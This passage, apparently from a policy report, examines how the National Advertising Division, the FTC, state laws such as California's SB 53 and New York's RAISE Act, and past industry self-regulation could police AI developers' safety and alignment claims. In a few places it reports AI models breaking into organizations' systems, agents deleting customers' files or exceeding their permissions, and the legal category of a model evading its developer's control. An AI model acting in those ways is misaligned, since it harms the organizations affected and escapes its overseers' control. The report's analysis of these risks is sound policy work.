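One difference is that phone companies' claims last long enough to be worth challenging. AT&T's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), filed against BBB National Programs, recounts NAD's objections to T-Mobile's "Price Lock" claims in 2022 and again in 2024. Amy Mudge, also of BakerHostetler, says a full case takes about six months. By the time NAD ruled on a claim about one AI model, the developer would probably be advertising a different one.

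The 20-day fast track could handle some simple claims, such as being first on a public leaderboard, but not a dispute over whether an alignment test is sound. A quick ruling might also still matter after the model is replaced, because developers reuse their slogans. Mudge said that some companies bring a narrow fast-track case as a warning to a rival, then use the result to press it to drop similar claims.

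Developers may also fear that complaining would lead to challenges against their own claims. In 2025 ZenBusiness, which helps people set up companies, won a case against its competitor Tailor Brands. A few months later NAD recommended changes to some of ZenBusiness's own claims after Tailor Brands challenged them. If Anthropic persuaded NAD that an in-house test can't support a "best-aligned" claim, OpenAI could use that decision against Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 was better aligned than other developers' models.

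Developers could also be leaving their rivals' claims alone as long as their rivals do the same. There is no public evidence of such an understanding, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from a lack of interest in NAD.

Developers can also attack each other in public, which is more satisfying than going to NAD. A developer that thinks a rival's benchmark chart is misleading can post its own the same afternoon. NAD, by contrast, offers a challenger almost no publicity. The parties must keep a pending case confidential, and afterward they may not issue a press release about the decision or show it to customers. In one of BakerHostetler's cases, a challenger sent a decision to important customers during negotiations over shelf space, and NAD removed the challenger from the appeal.

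Cost is probably the weakest of these explanations and fear of exposure the strongest. Phone companies already face regular challenges, so filing another adds little risk. The first AI developer to file a complaint would take on most of the risk, but that complaint might lead to many more.

### Who pays and who sits on the panel

BBB National Programs says filing fees cover "some of the administrative costs" of reviewing advertising. If every outside challenger whose case closed in 2025 had paid the top rate for its track, the fees would have totaled about $4.4 million. Companies presumably also pay to be National Partners.

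Four advertising trade associations and BBB National Programs itself nominate the pool of NARB members who hear appeals. Members can serve up to three two-year terms. A five-member panel needs three votes to decide a case, so the three members from advertisers can outvote the agency and public members.

BBB National Programs added 15 people to the pool for 2026. Four run advertising agencies, and six work in marketing or advertising at companies such as Crayola and Kraft Heinz. The five new public members all teach subjects such as advertising and communication. They should all be good at working out what a customer would understand by "our best-aligned model", but nothing in their job titles suggests that they could tell a good alignment test from a bad one.

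NAD would have to bring in outside experts before it made its decision. An appeal couldn't easily make up for their absence, because the panel may not consider evidence that NAD didn't have.

The conflict-of-interest rules automatically bar a panelist whose employer competes directly with the advertiser, but not one whose employer is a major customer or investor. This gap matters more in AI than in most industries. Panelists must still step aside if they think they can't be unbiased, and the parties can object to them.

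### Whether the judges favor large companies

The appeal record provides little evidence about bias. BBB National Programs' report for 2025 gives conflicting figures. Its summary table lists eight appeals heard, with the original decision upheld in all of them. Its list of individual cases shows six decisions upheld, one upheld in part and one overturned, in a dispute between Charter and T-Mobile. In 2024, panels upheld three of NAD's decisions, upheld one in part and overturned one. If the list is right, panels fully upheld nine of 13 decisions in two years. That could mean NAD is usually right, or that panels seldom examine its work closely.

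The case list gives slightly more support to the suspicion that large companies do better. Of the six cases in 2025 in which NAD found the advertising fully supported, Procter & Gamble won three, all against GuruNanda, a much smaller oral-care company. GuruNanda won both its challenges to another small company, Oral Essentials, but succeeded in only one of its four challenges to Procter & Gamble, and only in part. Procter & Gamble also brought eight challenges, which makes it one of NAD's most frequent customers.

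But Procter & Gamble can afford better studies than GuruNanda, and better evidence is a legitimate reason to win. Procter & Gamble does less well against companies its own size. In cases that BBB National Programs lists for 2024, NAD recommended that the company change its advertising after complaints from Henkel and Colgate-Palmolive.

NAD has also ruled against many companies that use and pay for the system. AT&T counts 16 decisions against T-Mobile from 2022 to 2025, and NAD twice recommended changes to AT&T's own claims in September 2025. Showing bias would require comparing cases with equally good evidence, which outsiders can't do while so much of the evidence is confidential.

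NAD's best protection against its funders is that they have competing interests. If it favored AT&T, it would annoy T-Mobile and Verizon, which also bring cases. A body funded only by frontier developers would lose this protection whenever they all wanted the same thing, such as a low standard of proof for the word "safe".

### How many companies obey

This is how the cases that NAD closed in 2025 ended, with the abbreviations that BBB National Programs uses:

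| Outcome | Competitor | Monitoring | Public interest | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims supported (SUB) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Claims modified or discontinued (MOD/DISC) | 41 | 17 | 0 | 58 |
| Some supported, some modified or discontinued (S/M/D) | 19 | 7 | 2 | 28 |
| Closed administratively (AC) | 12 | 7 | 0 | 19 |
| Compliance check (COM) | 19 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Compliance check, then referral (COM/RTG) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
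| Referred to a government agency (RTG) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 106 | 34 | 3 | 143 |

Twelve cases, or about 8%, ended in referral. T-Mobile was by far the largest of the companies, which also included two sellers of replacement air-purifier filters and a hair-color brand.

BBB National Programs says companies comply with more than 90% of case decisions. That roughly fits the number of referrals, but it is the organization's own figure, and NAD isn't in a good position to verify it. Kaufman, who used to work at the FTC, pointed out that the FTC has a division that checks whether companies obey its orders, while NAD relies on challengers and other third parties to notice violations. A company that promised to change an advertisement and didn't would presumably count as compliant until someone complained.

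Four of the 24 compliance checks that NAD closed in 2025 ended in referral. People usually ask for a check because they already suspect a problem, so the failure rate among all companies should be lower than one in six.

Referrals averaged 12 a year from 2013 to 2020 and five a year from 2021 to 2024. They rose from five in 2023 to nine in 2024 and 12 in 2025. BBB National Programs called the low numbers after 2021 "a positive sign", but they could also mean that NAD was reluctant to refer companies that deserved it, as AT&T alleges.

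A company can also comply with every decision and change very little. AT&T's complaint lists NAD objections from November 2022, November 2024, January 2025 and May 2025 to T-Mobile's claims about saving 20%. The offers and disclosures differed, so this doesn't prove that T-Mobile ignored a decision. But an AI developer could easily do something similar by dropping a claim about one model and making a slightly different claim about the next.

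Compliance can also come too late. NAD expects companies to remove a rejected claim from old social media posts and to ask retailers and influencers to do the same. A developer could do all of this and still keep most of the benefit of a claim that news outlets repeated on launch day.

### AT&T's fight with NAD

In October 2025 AT&T, one of NAD's most frequent users, argued that NAD's rules weren't binding. It had launched a commercial in which the actor Luke Wilson called T-Mobile "the master of breaking promises", according to MediaPost's *NAD Retracts Demand That AT&T Pull Ad Criticizing T-Mobile*. The commercial also described T-Mobile as the "most challenged for deceptive ads", and AT&T said in a press release that NAD had asked T-Mobile to correct its claims 16 times in four years.

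The next day, October 24, BBB National Programs (2025) announced that AT&T had broken the rule against using NAD's decisions for promotion, and demanded that AT&T remove the material immediately. AT&T says several television networks then stopped showing the commercial.

AT&T sued on October 30 in federal court in Texas. It argued that it had only added up facts NAD had published, that it had never signed a contract to follow NAD's procedures, and that the First Amendment would prevent a court from ordering it to withdraw true statements. It also called NAD's process "broken" and accused T-Mobile of using extensions and delays to keep misleading advertisements running for months.

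T-Mobile then declined to answer one of AT&T's complaints, which challenged T-Mobile's claim to have more 5G capacity than its competitors. T-Mobile said that it strongly supported NAD but would not take part while the lawsuit was pending. BBB National Programs announced that NAD would refer the matter to the FTC and state attorneys general.

On December 18, BBB National Programs withdrew its demand "in all respects" and accepted that the commercial drew on public information, according to The Desk (2025). AT&T dropped its lawsuit the next day. Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* (2025) quotes a T-Mobile spokesperson as saying AT&T had made clear it would bury "a small, non-profit industry organization" in expensive litigation.

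T-Mobile had an obvious interest in that explanation, and NAD may simply have had a weak case. Its rule covers the parties to a proceeding, and AT&T says it wasn't a party to several of the 16. The dispute was also about publicity, not whether NAD had judged an advertisement correctly. But the episode isn't encouraging for anyone who wants NAD to stand up to companies as rich as the frontier developers. No court ruled on the case, so it remains unclear whether NAD's procedures legally bind the companies that take part.

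The two companies didn't abandon NAD, though. On January 8, 2026, NAD ruled on another of AT&T's challenges, finding some of T-Mobile's claims about price increases supported and recommending changes to others. T-Mobile said it would appeal, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain T-Mobile Claims Supported, Recommends Modifications to Others* (2026).

### Why companies obey, and whether AI developers would

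A company like T-Mobile has a good reason to cooperate with NAD because it wants to use NAD again. It can hardly expect AT&T and Verizon to answer its complaints if it ignores theirs. Mudge said that companies play "the long game" at NAD and don't want a reputation for flouting the rules. This incentive would have almost no effect on a frontier developer that has never brought a case and doesn't plan to.

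Losing access to advertising space wouldn't hurt a developer much either. Platforms may remove an advertisement that NAD reports to them, but developers publish many of their most important claims on their own websites, and journalists spread them for free.

A referral should worry a developer more because it can lead to a government investigation, although NAD can't force an agency to open one. Private lawsuits are a risk too. The parties agree not to subpoena NAD's files, but a competitor or a customer's lawyer can read the published reasoning and look for their own evidence. Complying doesn't remove the risk. JBS said it would follow the appeal panel's decision on its net zero pledge, and New York's attorney general sued it over the pledge anyway.

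Public embarrassment might have more effect on AI developers than on most advertisers. Few people would notice a referral over air-purifier filters, but news that OpenAI had refused to show its evidence for a safety claim would reach customers, investors and legislators. Developers that market themselves as more responsible than their competitors would have the most to lose.

Many companies also obey because they have little to lose by it. Apple agreed to follow NAD's recommendations after it had released most of the missing features. A developer would probably agree just as readily to add a footnote to a benchmark chart, but it would have far more reason to fight a recommendation to stop calling a model safe, because customers would then ask why it was still selling the model.

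## The government enforcement behind the watchdog

The risk that an NAD referral poses to a developer depends on how the FTC usually responds. The best available counts are several years old. Mary Engle, then the FTC's associate director for advertising practices, reviewed the 50 referrals the agency received between January 2011 and mid-August 2016. Only one had led to law enforcement action, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Associate Director for Advertising Practices Elucidates the Commission’s Handling of Referrals*. The FTC had opened and closed formal investigations in four more. In 11 cases the company went back to NAD, and in another 11 the FTC's staff took no action or the outcome was unclear.

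Alexander Goldman, an attorney at NAD, made a more encouraging count in 2019, which BBB National Programs published. It leaves out cases that were still open and ones where the FTC had no jurisdiction:

| What happened after the referral | 2015–2016 | 2017–2018 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The company returned to NAD | 9 | 4 |
| The company changed or dropped the advertising | 5 | 9 |
| The FTC investigated and took no further action | 1 | 2 |
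| The FTC took no action | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 19 |

Goldman counted 30 of these 38 cases as resolved, and warned companies that ignoring NAD was a gamble "unlikely to pay off". The two counts are compatible because the FTC rarely sues after a referral but often contacts the company, which is usually enough to resolve the case. About two-thirds of the companies NAD referred in 2017 and 2018 had never taken part in one of its cases, and a call from a federal agency probably shocked many of them. It would shock OpenAI or Google less, because their lawyers know how rarely the FTC sues.

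The FTC can be quick when a company gives in. Conair dropped its claim that Cuisinart was "The Most Trusted Name in the Kitchen" about two months after NAD referred it to the FTC in 2018. Cases that go to court are much slower, and developers could release several generations of AI models before one is resolved. In December 2013, NAD referred a supplement seller's claims about eliminating gray hair. The FTC sued 17 months later and announced a judgment of $391,335 in September 2016.

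The FTC can also decline a referral quickly. In February 2020, NAD referred a company that advertised a "Free Credit Score" and allegedly didn't make clear that customers had to subscribe. The FTC closed the matter by April, citing its resources, priorities and the severity of any harm to consumers, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's April Closing Letters*. Engle once explained that her division's chief of staff reviewed each referral first and did most of the work alone, LexBlog reported. One person can follow up on many referrals by phone, but analyzing an alignment test would take more staff.

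The FTC might have more reason to spend staff time on a referral about AI, though, because a false claim that an agent stays within its permissions could do far more damage than a misleading credit offer.

### The FTC's AI cases

The FTC announced five cases in September 2024, in a sweep it called Operation AI Comply. Three were about schemes that promised people easy income from online stores. Another was against DoNotPay, which sold what it called a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The case was a straightforward use of the rule that a company must have evidence for a claim before making it. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted for the case.

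The fifth case was against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant that could produce customer reviews. The FTC alleged that subscribers could use it to write fake ones, and a 2024 order banned Rytr from offering any AI service that generates reviews. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, presenting the decision as a response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It concluded that the facts it had alleged didn't amount to a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, according to Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026).

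The FTC had accused Rytr of selling a tool that others might misuse, not of exaggerating what the tool could do, so dropping that theory does little to protect a developer that makes false claims about its own model. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that opposes some of the FTC's newer ideas about AI, still accepts the DoNotPay and Workado cases as ordinary enforcement. It also lists cases against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, and Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners. But the Rytr case shows that a new majority can undo a final order in little more than a year, and a developer might reasonably wait for a friendlier commission before giving in.

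Of these cases, Evolv's probably comes closest to involving a claim about AI safety. Its customers included schools, and the FTC alleged that it had exaggerated its scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. Even so, people can test that kind of claim directly, by carrying a knife through a scanner.

More recently, the FTC brought a case against Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms that sold local businesses a service called Active Listening. They said it used AI to pick up conversations near people's phones, televisions and smart speakers, then aimed advertisements at anyone who sounded ready to buy. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* reports that the companies were actually reselling email lists from data brokers. The FTC's orders became final on August 26, 2026, and require Cox to pay $880,000 and the other two firms to pay a combined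 $50,000.

The FTC added that if Active Listening had worked as advertised, collecting people's voices without proper consent would itself have been illegal. It also charged the two smaller firms with giving Cox the marketing materials it used to mislead customers. A frontier model developer that gives resellers misleading sales material might likewise be responsible for what they tell their customers.

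None of these cases required the FTC to decide a hard question about AI. DoNotPay had no test to support its claims, and Cox didn't have the kind of product it described. A frontier developer would have a working model and hundreds of pages of test results, so the dispute would be about what those results mean.

### The ruling against in-house trials

Until 2026, the FTC could bring an advertising case in federal court or try it before its own administrative law judge, with an appeal to its own commissioners. On March 20, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that trying deceptive advertising claims in-house is unconstitutional.

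The case was about Intuit, which advertised a version of its TurboTax software as free for "simple tax returns". Most American taxpayers don't have simple returns as Intuit defined them. The FTC first asked a federal court in California for an immediate order against the advertisements, but the court refused. The FTC then dropped that lawsuit and tried the case in-house, where it won. Its 20-year order restricted how Intuit could use the word "free" for any of its products.

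Jones (2026), in *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, reasoned in three steps:

1. Under the Constitution, only federal courts can decide disputes over "private rights", which include the kinds of claims that courts have traditionally heard.
2. Deceptive advertising is close enough to fraud and deceit, which courts have heard for centuries. In each, someone makes a false statement that matters to a customer. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent or damage, but Jones thought the common core was enough.
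3. The FTC's own judge therefore had no power to decide the case.

The Justice Department decided not to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling. Its letter to Congress called the decision narrow because it covers only deceptive advertising and the FTC can still bring those claims in federal court (Department of Justice, 2026). But deceptive advertising is the category that matters for judging claims about AI.

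The ruling is binding only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but that limit may matter little in practice. A company can appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, which is how Intuit, a California company, was able to appeal to the Fifth Circuit. OpenAI and Anthropic also have customers in Texas, so they could do the same.

The Intuit ruling also makes it harder for the FTC to get refunds. In 2021 the Supreme Court's *AMG Capital Management* decision stopped the agency from going straight to court for refunds in most deception cases. The FTC could still take the slower route of winning an in-house order first and then suing for refunds. Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the ruling essentially removes the first step. Ferguson has asked Congress to let the agency seek refunds directly,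 according to Simpson Thacher. Without that power, a developer that lost in court over a misleading safety claim might have to stop making the claim but get to keep what it had earned from it, unless it had also broken a specific FTC rule or another statute.

The less obvious effect is on who weighs the evidence. In an appeal from an in-house order, such as POM Wonderful's, the court largely accepts the FTC's view of which experts to believe. When the FTC sues in federal court, a trial judge hears both sides' experts and decides which to believe. That may be fairer to a developer whose test the FTC's experts dislike. But the FTC could lose a case about alignment simply because the experts disagree, and its lawyers will take that into account when NAD refers such a case to them.

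Companies still settle; the Cox orders, for example, became final five months after the ruling. But a developer with plenty of money for lawyers has better reasons to fight than it did in 2025.

### "Suppression of accuracy"

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI companies that secretly steer their models' answers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains the commissioners' argument. Developers have told customers in their marketing, explicitly or by implication, that their products try to give the best and most reliable answer they can, so a developer that steers a model away from the correct answer without telling users may have deceived them.

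The proposal is partly aimed at state laws. An executive order from President Trump had told the FTC to address state laws that make developers alter truthful outputs, and the FTC gave Colorado's AI law as an example. The agency says a developer could deceive customers even if it steered the model to comply with such a law. The developer could avoid this by clearly disclosing that the model puts other aims ahead of what users asked for or expect.

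People ask chatbots for medical and financial advice, and FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) reasonably treats the integrity of the answers as a consumer protection issue. If a developer secretly trained a model to recommend its investors' products, most people would call that deceptive.

The objections are strong, though. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) points out that the FTC didn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived customer. It also argues that choosing how a model answers is a form of editing, which the First Amendment protects. In 2004 the FTC refused to act against Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to judge the content of the news. Judging whether a chatbot's political answers are accurate would put the agency in the same position.

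The National Consumer Law Center argues in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC wrongly assumes reducing bias in an AI system makes it less accurate. If a lender's model underrates applicants from one neighborhood, correcting that bias would make the model more accurate. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, want the agency to withdraw the statement and return to its core work of protecting consumers.

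The FTC's broad reading of a general word like "helpful" is the most interesting part for NAD. If "helpful" implies a promise about the accuracy of every answer, then "safe" and "aligned" must imply broad promises too, and developers would need evidence for all of them. But the FTC applied this reading to a particular political complaint, ideological bias, and it hasn't proposed a similar statement about safety claims. The agency might be much more receptive to referrals that fit its current interests.

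### The demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC has started to look at safety directly. On October 14, 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a person familiar with the investigation who said the agency wants marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

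With these documents, the FTC, unlike NAD, can compare a developer's advertising with its internal incident records and check whether the company knew of something that made a claim misleading. When the FTC investigated OpenAI in 2023, it also asked for the company's research on what consumers understood about its products, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. Such research would help settle what people take a phrase like "best-aligned" to mean.

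An investigation of this size makes the threat of a referral more believable, because the FTC has shown it will demand records from the largest developers. It may also make any single referral less important, because a company already answering a 50-page subpoena won't worry much about a letter from NAD on one sentence of its launch post.

The FTC went further on October 26, demanding testimony from Anthropic executives on the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but the FTC named only Anthropic. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm this.

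There are other reasons to worry that politics affects whom the FTC pursues. Ferguson co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which accused Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems a week before the subpoenas went out. In January 2026 NewsGuard (2026), which rates the reliability of news outlets, asked the FTC to drop a demand for its documents, citing hostile statements by officials, including the head of another federal agency, who had called NewsGuard "Orwellian". The FTC approved the "suppression of accuracy" proposal by a vote of 2–0, although Congress designed the commission to have five members.

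None of this proves that the FTC chose Anthropic for political reasons. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real organizations' systems, and both companies received subpoenas. The FTC would deserve criticism if it ignored those incidents. But NAD's leverage has to work on every advertiser in about the same way, and it won't if developers think the FTC has favorites. A developer on good terms with the administration could ignore a referral, while one the administration dislikes might drop a sound claim to avoid giving the FTC another reason to investigate. NAD would then be helping to enforce political preferences, even if it had judged the claim fairly.

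### Competitors, investors and state attorneys general

A company can sue a competitor under the Lanham Act, without the FTC, over false or misleading statements of fact in its advertising. It can ask for an order to stop the statements, damages and sometimes the competitor's profits. Each side can demand the other's internal documents. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that only someone with a commercial interest in sales or reputation can sue, so customers and safety non-profits can't.

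A Lanham Act case differs from a NAD case mainly in who has the burden of proof. At NAD, the advertiser must show that it had evidence for its claim. Under the Lanham Act, the rival generally has to prove that the claim is false or misleading, and showing that the advertiser lacked evidence usually isn't enough. If OpenAI simply called Astra the world's most aligned model, Anthropic would have to prove that it isn't, without any agreed way to measure alignment.

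Claims that cite tests are easier to challenge, because a rival can win by showing that the tests don't establish what the advertiser says they do. For example, OpenAI advertises that Astra had unintended outcomes far less often than Claude Fable 5.1 on one of OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic could argue that the test was unfair to its model without having to show which model is better aligned. The fear that keeps developers away from NAD is probably stronger here, since the loser could owe money and both companies would have to hand over records.

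Securities law covers claims that advertising law may miss, such as an executive's remarks in an interview, if they mislead investors about something important. In March 2024 two investment advisers that had exaggerated their use of AI, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In April 2025 federal authorities charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that he told investors the app made purchases with AI, when workers in the Philippines were making them by hand.

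These were again claims about whether a company had any working AI at all. An investor who sued a frontier developer for fraud over the claim "best-aligned" would have to show that the company knew the claim was misleading or was reckless about it, and would have to connect the claim to a loss. A false statement about a model's abilities could easily affect the share price, but one about a remote risk of catastrophe might not affect it until the catastrophe happened.

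State attorneys general can enforce their own consumer protection laws. Curi reported that a group of them sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The claims at issue are much closer to ordinary safety claims than any that NAD or the FTC has decided on. NAD can also refer cases to state attorneys general, so it doesn't depend entirely on the FTC's priorities.

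### False statements about catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, targets the statements that fit advertising rules worst. It bars frontier developers, defined by the computing power they use in training, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such a statement about whether they are following their own published safety frameworks.

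The ban covers more than advertising. It could apply to a system card, a blog post or an answer to a reporter, so nobody would have to argue about whether the statement was meant to sell something. The person misled also doesn't have to be a customer.

But "catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of three listed types: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading its developer's or user's control. A claim that a model is "the best at coding" is well outside this definition. A claim that it is "our best-aligned model" might fall within it if the developer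 was referring to the risk of losing control of the model, but probably not if the developer meant that the model deletes fewer files by mistake.

The law makes an exception for a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer's sincere belief isn't enough without good grounds. This is close to the FTC's reasonable basis rule and leads to the same difficulty. A judge would have to decide how much testing makes it reasonable to say that a catastrophe is unlikely. Courts have had less than a year to work on that question.

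Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, though a finding that it had misled the public about a catastrophic risk would surely hurt it more than the fine. Smaller frontier developers are also banned from making false statements about risk, but this penalty applies only to large ones.

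SB 53 also covers broken promises. A large developer must publish its safety framework, and California can impose the same penalty if the developer fails to follow it. NAD, by contrast, could only have asked Anthropic to reword its safety policy. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law enforces only its current promises.

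New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in their safety documents, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The attorney general can sue large developers over false statements once the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law also requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California normally allows.

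The federal government may try to block state laws like these. The FTC argues that federal law overrides Colorado's AI law where the two conflict, because the state law appears to make developers change what their models say. That argument wouldn't obviously work against a state ban on false statements, since the FTC Act already forbids companies from deceiving customers and a developer can easily obey both.

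## Where industry self-regulation has failed and where it has worked

Governments have brought so few cases about frontier AI that nobody can yet say how well a government-backed industry body would police it. Self-regulation has a much longer record in other industries. It mostly disappointed in chemicals, website privacy, credit ratings, cigarettes and aircraft certification, but did better in nuclear power and video games.

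### Chemical companies and free riding

In 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people polled didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to adopt.

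King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes a program with more than 100 recommended practices and almost no enforcement. The program called for companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress once a year, with no requirement for outside verification. One board member of the association that ran the program described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

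This encourages free riding, because if Responsible Care improves the industry's reputation, every member benefits, including those that spent nothing on pollution control. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already identified this kind of collective action problem as a weakness of the program.

King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, reduced pollution, using the emissions that 3,606 chemical facilities reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. Companies in the program were dirtier than comparable companies to begin with, and they improved more slowly. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half, but the companies that began improving faster after 1990 were those outside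 the program.

The evidence that Responsible Care didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the harmful effect was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. But *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used different methods to account for the kind of company that joins, and estimated that members' plants polluted 15.9% more than comparable plants.

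The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that the program reduced accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. Their other method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants.

The difference may be because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, while pollution mostly harms its neighbors. Companies therefore had good reason to use advice that prevented explosions. AI developers might likewise be quick to share ways of stopping agents from deleting customers' files, because deletions lose them business, but much slower to report an incident that nobody else had noticed.

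From 2005 the association required members to get certified by an independent third party. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* found no significant effect on accidents. Outside certification probably can't do much if the standard lets each company set its own targets.

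### Privacy seals and adverse selection

TRUSTe sold seals that websites could display to show that they handled customers' data properly. It relied mainly on the sites' assessments of themselves.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that ran automated tests for problems such as spam and spyware. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed the tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without one.

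A seal tells visitors something useful only if good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones had the seal, so a visitor who saw it should have trusted the site slightly less. This is an example of adverse selection. An untrustworthy site has more to gain from a seal than a well-known honest one, and it can get one if the certifier doesn't check carefully.

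TRUSTe lost a fee whenever it refused to certify a site. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected these findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. It could also have objected that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's rules didn't cover, since a site could send people hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies in effect that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good behavior. His reply again applies the FTC's "net impression" test, which seems right.

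In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle FTC allegations that it had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe's chief executive said the skipped reviews were less than 10% of those due, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (2014). The FTC (2015) unanimously approved a final order that bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies. A body that vouched for AI developers would also need evidence for its claims.

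Edelman also looked at BBBOnLine, a stricter privacy seal from the organization that ran NAD at the time. Only three of its 287 sites failed, or about 1%. This is weak evidence of quality, because sites that were no better than average would do at least that well about 7% of the time. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman estimated that those with the seal did worse, though the result wasn't statistically significant. The seal had issued only 631 certificates before it closed to new applicants, which suggests that a certifier that checks properly may struggle to find customers.

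NAD avoids most of this problem because it doesn't give winners a seal or let them advertise the result. A new body that awarded a "safe AI" badge would face the problem immediately, because the least careful developers would have the most use for the badge.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. They used to charge investors for this. In 1970, Moody's switched to charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

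Moody's began charging issuers before S&P did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap to compare the agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was larger, such as those whose issuers probably paid higher fees. The average increase was small, about a fifth of a rating category.

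Higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers, perhaps because issuers gave them more private information. Charging investors doesn't remove bias either, because investors who already own a bond want it rated highly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes evidence of this bias and reports that it was smaller when a company had more sophisticated investors.

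The conflict became much more dangerous when the agencies began rating complicated bundles of home loans. According to a Senate investigation summarized in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010), the three largest agencies doubled their revenue between 2002 and 2007, mostly from rating complex products. They gave their top rating, AAA, to many securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers). By 2010 the agencies had downgraded 93% of the AAA subprime securities issued in 2006, and 91% of those issued in 2007, to "junk" status.

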